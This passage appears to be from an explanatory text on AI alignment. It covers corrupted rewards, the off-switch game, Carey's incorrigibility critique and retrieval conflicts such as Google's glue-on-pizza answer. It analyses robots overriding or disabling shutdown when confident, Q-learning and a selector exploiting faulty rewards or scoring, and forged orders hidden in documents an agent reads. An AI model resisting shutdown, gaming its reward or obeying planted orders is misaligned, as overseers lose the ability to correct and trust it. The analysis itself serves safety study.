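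### Feedback from somewhere else

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets a learner in one state receive information about another state's reward. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should spend its time in the shower.

Suppose only the shower is corrupt, and its true reward is 0.25. In the shower, the robot receives a report that the shower is worth 1, but in each of the other three rooms it receives a report of 0.25 for the shower, so a majority vote gives the right answer.

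The guarantee requires that, for every state, the learner can get a report either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt. The second condition is the 2f + 1 rule for a central voter, with states in place of sensors. If two rooms in the house might be corrupt, the robot would need reports from five rooms. It has only four, so the designer would have to make one of them safe. Under either condition, the learner can find the true rewards in finite expected time, and its average regret per step then falls towards zero.

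The remedy also assumes that corruption depends on where the learner is when it gets a report, not on which state the report describes. This holds for a sensor that fails in a wet room, but not for a supervisor who mistakenly approves of robots in showers, because that supervisor would give the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that mistaken evaluations need a different analysis.

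They judge several sources of feedback by these conditions. Careful human evaluations can meet the conditions if they reach the robot in a laboratory that is safe from corruption. Stories about how people behave can too, because a robot can hear them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions, is a borderline case because an action mostly reveals the value of nearby states.

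In one example, a robot misreads a person's actions in one of two states, so the person appears to choose to stay there. Either the person prefers that state or the robot's perception fails there, and both explanations fit all of the robot's observations. If the robot considers a perception failure less likely, it stays in the wrong state permanently.

Actions can also be ambiguous when the robot perceives them perfectly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can infer when every action that suits one goal also suits another. For example, a person who wants only tea will switch on the kettle, while a person who wants breakfast may start with either the kettle or the toaster. If the second person is equally likely to start with either, the robot is twice as likely to see the kettle go on first when the person wants only tea. A robot that initially thought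 tea was 10% likely would raise that to only about 18%, and would still prepare breakfast. The person made no mistake, so making people more rational would not remove the limit.

### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues' other remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra feedback. The learner visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. If one state in a thousand is corrupt and it has the highest observed reward, a learner that always takes the highest reward will choose it, while a random choice from a long list will probably avoid it.

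The guarantee needs three assumptions: at most q of the n states are corrupt, the learner can reach and stay in any state, and good states are common. In particular, for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of the states must have a reward of δ or more. With the best choice of δ, which is 1 − √(q/n), the guarantee is

average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

With one corrupt state in 1,000, δ is about 0.968 and at least 32 states are on the list. The chance of picking the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and the average regret is at most about 0.06. With one corrupt room out of four, the bound on regret is 0.75, which is too loose to be useful.

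Choosing actions at random would not have the same effect as choosing states at random. Suppose one action leads to a sound state with a reward of 0.99, while a hundred others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. A learner that often acts at random will keep ending up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of picking the sound one.

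Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with Q-learning, which nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated total reward, and with a softmax version, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps each.

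| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was still about 0.92 in all three settings, so anyone who monitored only that figure would have thought it was doing well.

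The quantiliser did much better with two or four goal tiles, and its results there are close to what an even draw would give. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, for example, the expected reward is 4/5 × 0.9 = 0.72. With one goal tile, an even draw would give 0.45 for every δ in the table, because the same two tiles pass each threshold. The results for the higher thresholds, 0.13 and 0.05, are far lower, so the agent probably did not choose evenly between the two tiles. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this grid, because most of its tiles are poor.

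The averages also hide large differences between runs. A quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays on it, so with four goal tiles, about one run in five would be expected to earn nothing. That may be acceptable for many small, independent tasks, but not for a single system whose failure would be disastrous. Decoupled feedback is better where it is available, because it can identify the corrupt state.

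### Orders and the off switch

An order is also evidence about what somebody wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot is considering an action and has three options:

1. Act at once, which bypasses the person, for instance by disabling the off switch.
2. Defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.
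3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +2 if it is good and −3 if it is bad, and the robot believes it is good with probability p. If the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, the expected values are:

- acting: 2p − 3(1 − p)
- deferring: 0.7 × 2p − 0.3 × 3(1 − p)

| Robot's confidence | Act alone | Defer, person never errs | Defer, person errs 30% of the time | Best option with the fallible person |
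|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.50 | 0.60 | −0.21 | Switch off |
| 60% | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.48 | Defer |
| 90% | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.17 | Act alone |

When the person never errs, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives however confident the robot is, because the person allows every good action and stops every bad one. With a fallible person, the robot should defer only when its confidence is between about 39% and 78%, so at 90% it overrides the person.

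Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An order to stop is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good. The order lowers the robot's confidence that the action is good from 60% to 39%, or from 90% to 79%. Acting is worthwhile above 60%, so only the robot that started at 60% has a reason to obey. If the person erred 10% of the time, the robot would defer at any confidence up to 93%, and with an error rate of 1%, up to 99.3%. If the person erred half the time, an order would carry no information and the robot would never gain by deferring.

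The danger arises when the robot's 90% estimate is wrong. Suppose that only half of the actions it rates as 90% likely to be good are good. It expects to earn 1.50 by acting, but acting loses 0.50 on average, whereas deferring would have earned 0.25. The robot has the least reason to leave the off switch working when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A designer could make the robot doubt itself more, so that it treats a 90% probability as 60% and defers. If the 90% was correct, this reduces the value of each decision by 0.33. In their simulations, extra doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

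They also argue that some people should not have the switch. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to give the child a big red button.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends these results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to the same yes-or-no form as the numbers above. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not enough, though, since the robot at 90% is uncertain and still overrides the person.

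### Other sources of information

In the original game, the person's decision is the robot's only new evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of evidence might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide. Suppose the robot with 60% confidence can run its own test that is right 95% of the time. Acting only on a favourable result earns 1.08, compared with 0.48 for deferring to the person. A favourable result raises the robot's confidence to 97%, so it no longer has a reason to ask the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists having no other source of evidence as a third condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational person.

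The robot may also know something that the person does not. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that such private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown. If the robot has read a maintenance log that shows why an odd-looking action is sensible, it will expect the person to stop the action by mistake. Giving the person the log would help more than making the robot less sure of its own judgment.

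Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over the long-run version of this problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objects to the approach of Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game. MIRI argues that once a robot has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. That would be harmless if the robot had learned the right preferences, so the disagreement depends largely on whether the robot's hypotheses include those preferences.

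### Obedience when the robot's model is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when robots do not simply follow orders. In its model, a person gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to infer the person's preferences before choosing each action.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" first shows why a designer might want some disobedience. If the person sometimes errs and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better than by following every order. For example, a self-driving car should not obey a child who accidentally switches it to manual. The less rational the person, the more the robot can eventually gain by acting on its own judgement, although it learns more slowly from that person's orders.

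The benefit can disappear when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a café sells coffee in cups of 200, 300 and 400 ml, priced in proportion to their size. A robot assumes that people care only about volume and price, with a fixed weight on each. Depending on the weights, the smallest or the largest cup may be best, but the middle cup is never the single best choice. If the person orders the middle cup because it is the only one without milk, the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings a different cup.

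In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, robots that lacked some of those features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

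They also found an advantage in a simple method of inferring preferences, maximum likelihood estimation, which ignores the robot's prior and picks the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. A robot that uses it follows the first order whenever any preferences in its model could explain that order. Its actions also don't depend on how error-prone it assumes the person to be, at least for the kind of error they modeled. The theoretically optimal robot, which uses its prior, has neither property. Relying on the input is safer here than relying on the prior, because the prior is the part most likely to be wrong.

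This leads to a test for a bad model. The robot obeys every order at first, for ten orders in the simulations. For each order, it also checks whether it would have chosen the same action after inferring preferences from that order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. The coffee robot would fail this test whenever its owner ordered the middle cup. In the simulations, robots with the test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and equally well otherwise.

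### Carey's objection

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that some errors would still make such a robot ignore a shutdown order. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows.

In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates +54 where the true value is −50 and takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In 5% of all cases, such a robot serves a person for whom the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever orders people give.

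An off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty calculation values continuing at 2 or more for everybody and stopping at 0. No preference the robot considers possible would explain an order to stop, so it dismisses the order as human error. The coffee robot dismissed its owner's order for the same reason.

If the designer instead hard-codes the robot to stop on command, people can order the safe action first and then shutdown. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down would remove that incentive, but it would also make the working robots shut down. Another option is to give the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. Carey shows that this is fragile, because a tiny gain from avoiding the button,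 such as reusing its parts, is enough to change the robot's decision.

He also describes a fault that Milli and colleagues' test doesn't detect. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, and the robot predicts this "same action" with perfect accuracy. After the trial period, it carries out the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently.

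*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this is a real problem but replies that every method can fail if designers implement it wrongly. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. The reply is fair, but the post also says that some methods are more fragile than others. The off-switch result holds only if the robot's entire account of human preferences is sound, whereas a hard-coded stop needs only a few parts to work. Carey proposes a small module that engineers can verify thoroughly and that can override everything else. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module, and he does not solve that part of the design.

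### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Some later proposals make obedience to shutdown orders independent of the robot's confidence. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes the robot is trying to maximise human utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It instead offers a way to modify any goal so that the system accepts shutdown. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five objectives in strict order, with deference above the task reward, so no gain on the task can justify overriding the person.

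In the earlier example, a robot with this ranking would defer even at 90% confidence. Deferring loses 0.33 per decision if its confidence is right, but gains 0.75 if only half of such actions are good. Deferring is therefore better on average if more than about 31% of its confident judgements are mistaken in this way.

The case for deference is much stronger when the possible harm is larger. If a bad action causes a loss of 50 instead of 3, a robot that is 99% confident will still override the person. But if the action is in fact good only half the time, overriding is about 17 worse than deferring on average. Deference is better if more than about 1.4% of these judgements are mistaken. Few designers could show that a new system's errors are rarer than that, so for actions that could do severe harm, a fixed rule is safer than the robot's own calculation.

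A fixed rule still has to specify whose orders count, as the example of the toddler in the car shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires a system to accept shutdown requests only in specified circumstances. But the system must observe whether those circumstances hold, and its observation can also be false. Someone can also forge an order, for instance by hiding it in a document that an AI agent reads.

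As with braking, the evidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the example with severe harm, obeying a false order to stop loses at most 2, while obeying a false order to proceed can lose 50. A system can therefore accept a stop order on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before a dangerous action. This assumes that stopping is safe, which it may not be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

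## When a document contradicts what a language model remembers

In May 2024, Google began showing answers written by a language model above its search results. Roytburg (2024) reports in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* that one answer, about cheese sliding off pizza, advised people to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". In its blog post *AI Overviews*, Google blamed sarcastic posts on discussion forums. Another answer, which recommended eating rocks, came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Hardly any other web page discussed the question.

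Google had designed the feature to show only information that top web results supported. Both answers were grounded in this narrow sense, but they were false. A model trained on much of the web has very probably learned that glue is not a pizza ingredient, yet the feature still gave the answer.

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a supplied document contradicts what a model learned in training. Most knowledge conflicts arise in retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for documents about a question and passes both to the model. The document is the observation, and what the model learned is the prior.

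### How researchers measured these conflicts

Shayne Longpre and colleagues set the pattern in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took passages that contained the answer to a question, replaced that answer with a different one, and recorded which of the two a model gave. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) sets out their measure:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

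A model that gives the original answer 30 times, the substituted one 60 times and something else 10 times has a ratio of 30/90, or 33%. On questions similar to those in training, the models kept the original answer more often when it was a number or a date than when it was a name or a place. When a name replaced a number, they kept the original at least 83% of the time, which is sensible because a person's name can't answer a question about a year.

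Jian Xie and colleagues later reported in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) that models deferred to the text much more. Jeripity Venkata compares the two findings in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in the 2021 study, but adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time in Xie's. He attributes the gap to the quality of the false passages. A passage about Paris still mentions the Seine after the city's name is changed to London, whereas Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.

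In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) provide some support for this explanation. They replaced a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated on the same claim. All 31 models then favoured the false claim more, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. The two earlier studies also used different models, so the quality of the passages may not explain the whole gap.

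A high rate of following documents is good only if the documents are right. *ClashEval* (2024) measured the rate separately for correct and incorrect documents.

| Model | Followed the document when only the document was right | Followed it when only the model's own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
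| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted true documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many false ones. A model can therefore reject more false documents without rejecting more true ones. Newer models have since replaced all five in the table, so it is useful for that comparison but not as a guide to current systems.

### Familiarity, wording and stance

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. When a single false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another test, the model first answered unaided, and the next message presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Answering first may not have caused the whole drop, because that message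 also mentioned the disagreement.

In that second test, all five models were less likely to follow a false statement when its subject was well known, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 4 Maverick followed 85% of the false statements about the least-viewed third of subjects and 54% of those about the most-viewed third. When the false sentence came alone, four of the five models showed almost no such difference. So a model may have learned a fact well and still give it little weight unless something in the conversation brings it up.

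Familiarity matters less consistently than this suggests. Fouilhé and colleagues used prompts that gave a country the wrong capital and then asked for the right one. Of the 31 models they tested, 17 clearly relied more on memory when the country's name was more common in ordinary text, but the two largest Qwen3 models showed no such effect. They suggest that a model trained on enough data may store even rare facts firmly, or that their measure of how common a name is may not match those models' training data.

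Wording often mattered more. Changing a plain question to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points in tests by Fouilhé and colleagues. (Their abstract gives 80 points as the largest such effect.) An unrelated paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false claim and the question, raised one older model's rate of following the claim from 29% to 93%, but made many newer models follow it less. Most of the 31 models are small and the prompts are artificial, but shifts this large mean a single test can't establish how far a model trusts documents in general.

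The way a text phrases a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on 3,462 false claims, each phrased in 19 ways. They counted only facts that a model could answer correctly unaided. Models accepted a claim more often than average when it was phrased as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), in formal language, with an appeal to authority or emotion, or in the tone people use with small children. They accepted it less often when it was hedged with words such as "might", phrased as a question, or reported as somebody else's belief.

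A citation of a reference work, if genuine, is stronger evidence than "My brother believes", so it is reasonable for a model to give it more weight. But a liar can easily use a formal tone or a command, so neither should change the model's belief much. In two of the three model families that Du and colleagues studied, larger models accepted fewer false claims, while the third family's instruction-tuned models accepted most of them at nearly every size.

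### The prior and the evidence

These studies describe what models do. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, a preprint from October 2026, work out what a system should do. They suppose that a document and a model's memory give different answers, so at most one of them is right. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that it is the document:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

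This is the rule from the braking example, with logarithms so that the terms add. The prior odds compare how often the document and the model are right when they disagree. The other evidence could include how consistently the model gives its own answer when asked repeatedly.

The prior depends on the setting in which people use the system. Pham and Tran describe a setting by π, the share of the documents' answers that are right. In a conflict the document is right less often than π, because the two sources don't disagree when both are right. Suppose π is 80%, the model is right 90% of the time independently of the document, and their wrong answers always differ. Then the document alone is right in 8% of all cases, the model alone in 18%, and neither in 2%. So when they disagree, the document is right only 29% of the time (8 out of 28).

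For an obscure subject on which the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the document a 71% chance of being right. So it makes sense for models to resist documents more on familiar facts.

Suppose we also know that the model gives its answer in only one of six attempts, and that this happens five times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right. The table shows the results for three values of π, with the model still right 90% of the time overall.

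| Share of right documents, π | Document is right | Model is right | Neither is right | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | 26% | 15% | Give the document's answer |
| 50% | 26% | 47% | 26% | Abstain |
| 20% | 8% | 59% | 33% | Give the model's answer |

The best response is based on Pham and Tran's scoring, which gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer is then worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as for braking when the stakes are equal. The right decision is different in each of the three rows, even though the evidence is the same.

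### Why a fixed rule falls short

Most existing methods settle conflicts in the same way everywhere. Some follow the document, while others answer from memory. Pham and Tran show that the average score of any such rule is a straight line in π:

score at π = π × score on right documents + (1 − π) × score on wrong documents

Each score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Suppose a reader that follows documents scores 64 when they are right and −57 when they are wrong, while a reader that ignores them scores −1 in both cases. If a fraction π of the documents are right, the first reader scores −57 + 121π on average, so it beats the second only when π exceeds 56/121, or about 0.46.

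| π | Follow the document | Ignore it | Choose at random | Know π and pick the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −45 | −1 | −23 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −27 | −1 | −14 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 34 | −1 | 16 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 52 | −1 | 25 | 52 |

The figures of 64 and −57 are the mildest results from a group of methods that Pham and Tran tested. Their simplest reader, which answers in one step from the question and the document, scored 70.5 and −63.9, and its crossing is at about 0.47.

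Choosing at random between the two rules gives another straight line through the same crossing. Somebody who knows π can do better by switching rules at the crossing, so the score in the last column is flat up to that point and then rises. At each value of π, the best attainable score is the highest point on any possible line, including the lines for rules that use evidence about each question. These scores therefore form a convex curve, which bends upwards.

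The proof assumes that settings differ only in π, which means that right documents look the same in every setting, and so do wrong ones. An adversary who makes wrong documents look more convincing breaks that assumption. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gap between a good fixed rule and the curve. Pham and Tran describe their propositions as short consequences of Bayes' rule, so the practical case for their approach depends on measurements.

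### The GRACE benchmark

To take those measurements, Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE. It keeps each question the same and changes only the facts supplied with it, so any change in the score comes from the facts. The questions come from an existing collection, and the facts come from Wikidata, a public database. Each question has four versions:

- the supplied facts include the right answer
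- the fact that leads to the answer is missing
- a false fact replaces the right one
- the right fact and a false one both appear

In one example, the question is which Australian state has Melbourne as its capital, and the false fact points to Western Australia. The main results cover 675 questions, or 2,700 cases. The table shows scores for several methods using the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Method | Right fact | Missing fact | False fact | Both facts | Overall |
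|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reader | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 | 22.6 |
| USC (picks the most consistent of several answers) | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 | 29.4 |
| Astute RAG (starts from the model's memory) | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 | 21.7 |
| GenRead (ignores the supplied facts) | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Pham and Tran's system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 | 45.3 |

No existing method did well with both correct and incorrect facts. Relying on memory wasn't safe either, since Qwen on its own was right 43% of the time and wrong 45%. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the new system scored 35.0 overall, compared with 27.5 for the best existing method.

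Pham and Tran also mixed the right-fact and false-fact versions in different proportions and gave their system the true π each time. With Qwen, the system beat the best existing method by about 26 points when 10% or 25% of the documents were right, 21 points when 50% were, and 11 points when 75% were. They chose the best existing method for each mixture after seeing the scores, which favours the existing methods. A designer who knew π and picked the best fixed rule for it would therefore still have done worse than their system. Above 75%, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

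### Why the size of a disagreement does not show who is wrong

A system might try to avoid needing π by measuring how strongly the document changes the model's answer. Contrastive decoding uses the difference between the model's output with the document and without it. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and a word with a score one point higher is about 2.7 times as probable. Contrastive decoding changes the scores to

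new score = (1 + α) × score with the document − α × score without it

In the Melbourne example, suppose the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Without the document | With the document | Amplified, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Western Australia | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability of Victoria | 98% | 73% | 12% |

The false document makes the right answer less likely, but the model would still probably give it. Amplification doubles the document's influence, as if it were new information, and the model then gives the wrong answer. If the document had been right and the memory wrong, the same step would have corrected the model.

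One method, CAD, always uses α = 1. A variant called AdaCAD sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, from 0 if they are identical to about 0.69 if they don't overlap. The document therefore has more influence when the two sets differ more. But the divergence is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two sets doesn't change it, so α can be the same whether the document is wrong and the model is right or the reverse.

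Symmetry alone doesn't prove that the divergence is useless, because one kind of conflict might produce large values more often than the other. Pham and Tran's theorem therefore assumes that the size of the divergence doesn't depend on which source is right. Under that assumption, the divergence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and no rule that uses it can beat the best rule that ignores it.

Their data mostly fit this assumption. When Llama received a false fact, the average α was 0.375 if the model could answer the question unaided and 0.367 if it could not, a difference well within chance. For Qwen, both averages were 0.169. These comparisons cover only false documents, and a fuller test would also include true documents that contradict a wrong memory.

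The divergence tended to be somewhat larger for a false document than for a true one on the same question, as expected, because a false document contradicts every correct memory. A large divergence is therefore weak evidence against the document, but AdaCAD gives the document more weight as the divergence grows.

The damage shows in 267 cases in which Llama received a false fact but could answer the question correctly without any document.

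| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reader | 19.9% | 68.2% | 12.0% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 17.6% | 12.7% |
| Pham and Tran's system | 16.5% | 51.3% | 32.2% |

The simple reader usually detected a problem and declined to answer. Amplification turned most of those refusals into wrong answers and recovered almost none of what the model had learned. When the same questions came with correct facts, amplification with AdaCAD answered 92.8% correctly, compared with 81.1% for the simple reader, so amplification is a good choice where the documents are reliable.

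The simple reader's caution depended on the model. In the same situation, Qwen's simple reader was wrong 72.4% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge and told it not to follow either source blindly.

### A system with an explicit setting for trust

Pham and Tran's system works in four steps.

1. Write notes. The model lists what it has learned about the question and the supplied facts, and marks each note as confirming a fact, contradicting it, adding to it or linking it to the answer. It does this six times, and the system counts how many of the six lists include each note.
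2. Estimate confidence. A small network, trained on notes whose truth is known, estimates the probability that each note is true. The system turns this into words such as "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly".
3. Read both sources. The model receives the question, the unedited facts and the notes. It reports separately what each source supports and whether they conflict.
4. Choose or abstain. A second small program, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. It adjusts the document's answers for π and gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 50%.

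Repeating the first step helps separate knowledge from guesses. For a question about the biologist Richard Dawkins's doctoral adviser, all six lists correctly named Tinbergen, and only one included a false note about Tinbergen's own adviser.

The adjustment in the last step multiplies the odds of a document's answer by the ratio of the prior odds in the new setting to those in training. The selector's training data had π = 0.25, or prior odds of 1 to 3. Suppose the selector gives a document's answer a probability of 40%. If the user sets π to 0.75, the odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 86%, so the system gives that answer. At π = 0.1, the probability falls to 18%.

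Removing the notes lowered Qwen's overall score the most, by 21.7 points, almost to the simple reader's level. Removing the selector lowered it by 9.7 points. When the system presented every note as certain, the score fell by 7.1 points because false notes then misled the reader.

Pham and Tran had first tried letting the model delete any supplied fact it rejected. The model identified false facts fairly well, but its deletions worked no better than random ones because they removed links the reader needed. As with the sensor gate that discarded good readings, giving a doubtful input less weight worked better than removing it.

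### What the results do not settle

π is known by construction in GRACE, but in ordinary use somebody has to estimate it, for instance by checking a sample of retrieved documents. A rough estimate may be enough, since Qwen's overall score on GRACE's full mix of cases stayed between 43.4 and 45.3 at every tested setting of π from 0.1 to 0.5. But at 0.99, its score on false facts fell to −63.7, the same as the simple reader's.

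A single estimate of reliability can also hide large differences between sources. Suppose 95% of the answers in retrieved web pages are right, but only 30% of those in joke-filled forum threads. The prior odds that an answer is right are then 19 to 1 for all pages together and 3 to 7 for the threads. A system that used the overall figure for every source would overrate the odds for a thread's answer by a factor of about 44, unless other evidence identified the thread as a joke. After the pizza answer, Google limited satire and user-written content and stopped showing AI answers to some nonsensical queries. In Pham and Tran's terms, it lowered π for some sources and abstained more often.

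Counting the pages that give a value for π isn't a reliable way to estimate it either, because pages can repeat each other's mistakes. Roytburg cites a report by The Verge that Google's feature later gave the glue advice again, this time citing a Business Insider article about the original mistake. That article was not an independent source, because it was repeating the feature's own advice.

The method also needs a model with useful knowledge of its own. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen's unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time. The new system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the simple reader. Raising π to 0.99 increased the new system's score to 8.8 because the system then mostly followed the documents.

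The results on other data are mixed. Pham and Tran developed the system on GRACE and call their scores there an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere. They fixed the method and their predictions before testing it on *ClashEval*, where 89% of the documents are altered. With Llama, the system beat AdaCAD by 21 points and the simple reader by 11, but it still scored −29.1, below the 0 that a system would get by never answering. GenRead scored −9.5 by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of the questions.

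The selector caused much of this loss. It gave answers an average probability of 49% of being right, but only 18% were, and setting π to its true value barely reduced the error. Adjusting for π gives correct probabilities only if the original ones were correct, and the selector had learned from database facts, whereas *ClashEval* uses ordinary prose.

An earlier version also exploited a fault in its scoring. The rule used to both train the selector and score its answers counted an answer as right if it contained the correct name anywhere, so the selector learned to prefer long answers that listed several names. Under a strict rule, its score fell from 48.9 to 19.2. This is a small-scale example of the corrupted-reward problem from the previous section, and Pham and Tran corrected it before producing the results above. They report these failures openly, which makes the rest more credible,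 but the paper is too recent for other researchers to have repeated the work.

### The case for following the document

Sometimes the document is newer than the model's training data. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before that final would probably name Argentina in all six lists of notes. The agreement would be misleading because all six lists draw on the same outdated training data, just as repeated readings from one sensor share a constant offset. Checking for consistency can therefore reveal that a model is guessing, but not that its information is out of date.

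Pham and Tran's Qwen system showed a loss of this kind on questions about organisations, including their owners and chief executives. When the supplied facts were right, it scored 16 points lower than the simple reader. There were only 56 such questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Comparing a document's date with the end of the model's training would help with such questions, because a recent document deserves more trust on anything that may have changed.

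An answer faithful to a document is also easier to check than one from memory, because the reader can inspect the source. Google built its feature to show links, and a reader who followed the link from the glue advice could have seen the forum post behind it. But links protect only the readers who follow them, and many people use such answers to avoid opening the sources.

A system can keep that advantage while still reporting conflicts. Pham and Tran's reader gives both answers. For example, it reports that the supplied information names the Alabama Hall of Fame as John Steinbeck's award, while the model recalls the Nobel Prize in Literature. When Qwen was given false facts, the share of cases with a wrong answer and no warning of a conflict fell from 69% to 11%. The system also reported a conflict in 13% of the cases in which the supplied facts were right. Pham and Tran haven't tested whether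 people read such warnings or act on them.

For some tasks, it doesn't matter whether the document is true. A lawyer who asks what a contract requires wants the terms in the contract, even if they are unusual or mistaken. GRACE would count a faithful report of a false document as an error, while a grounding benchmark would count it as a success. Models can often tell these tasks apart if the user makes the request clear. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only the document, they followed the false sentence nearly every time, but when he told them to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time.

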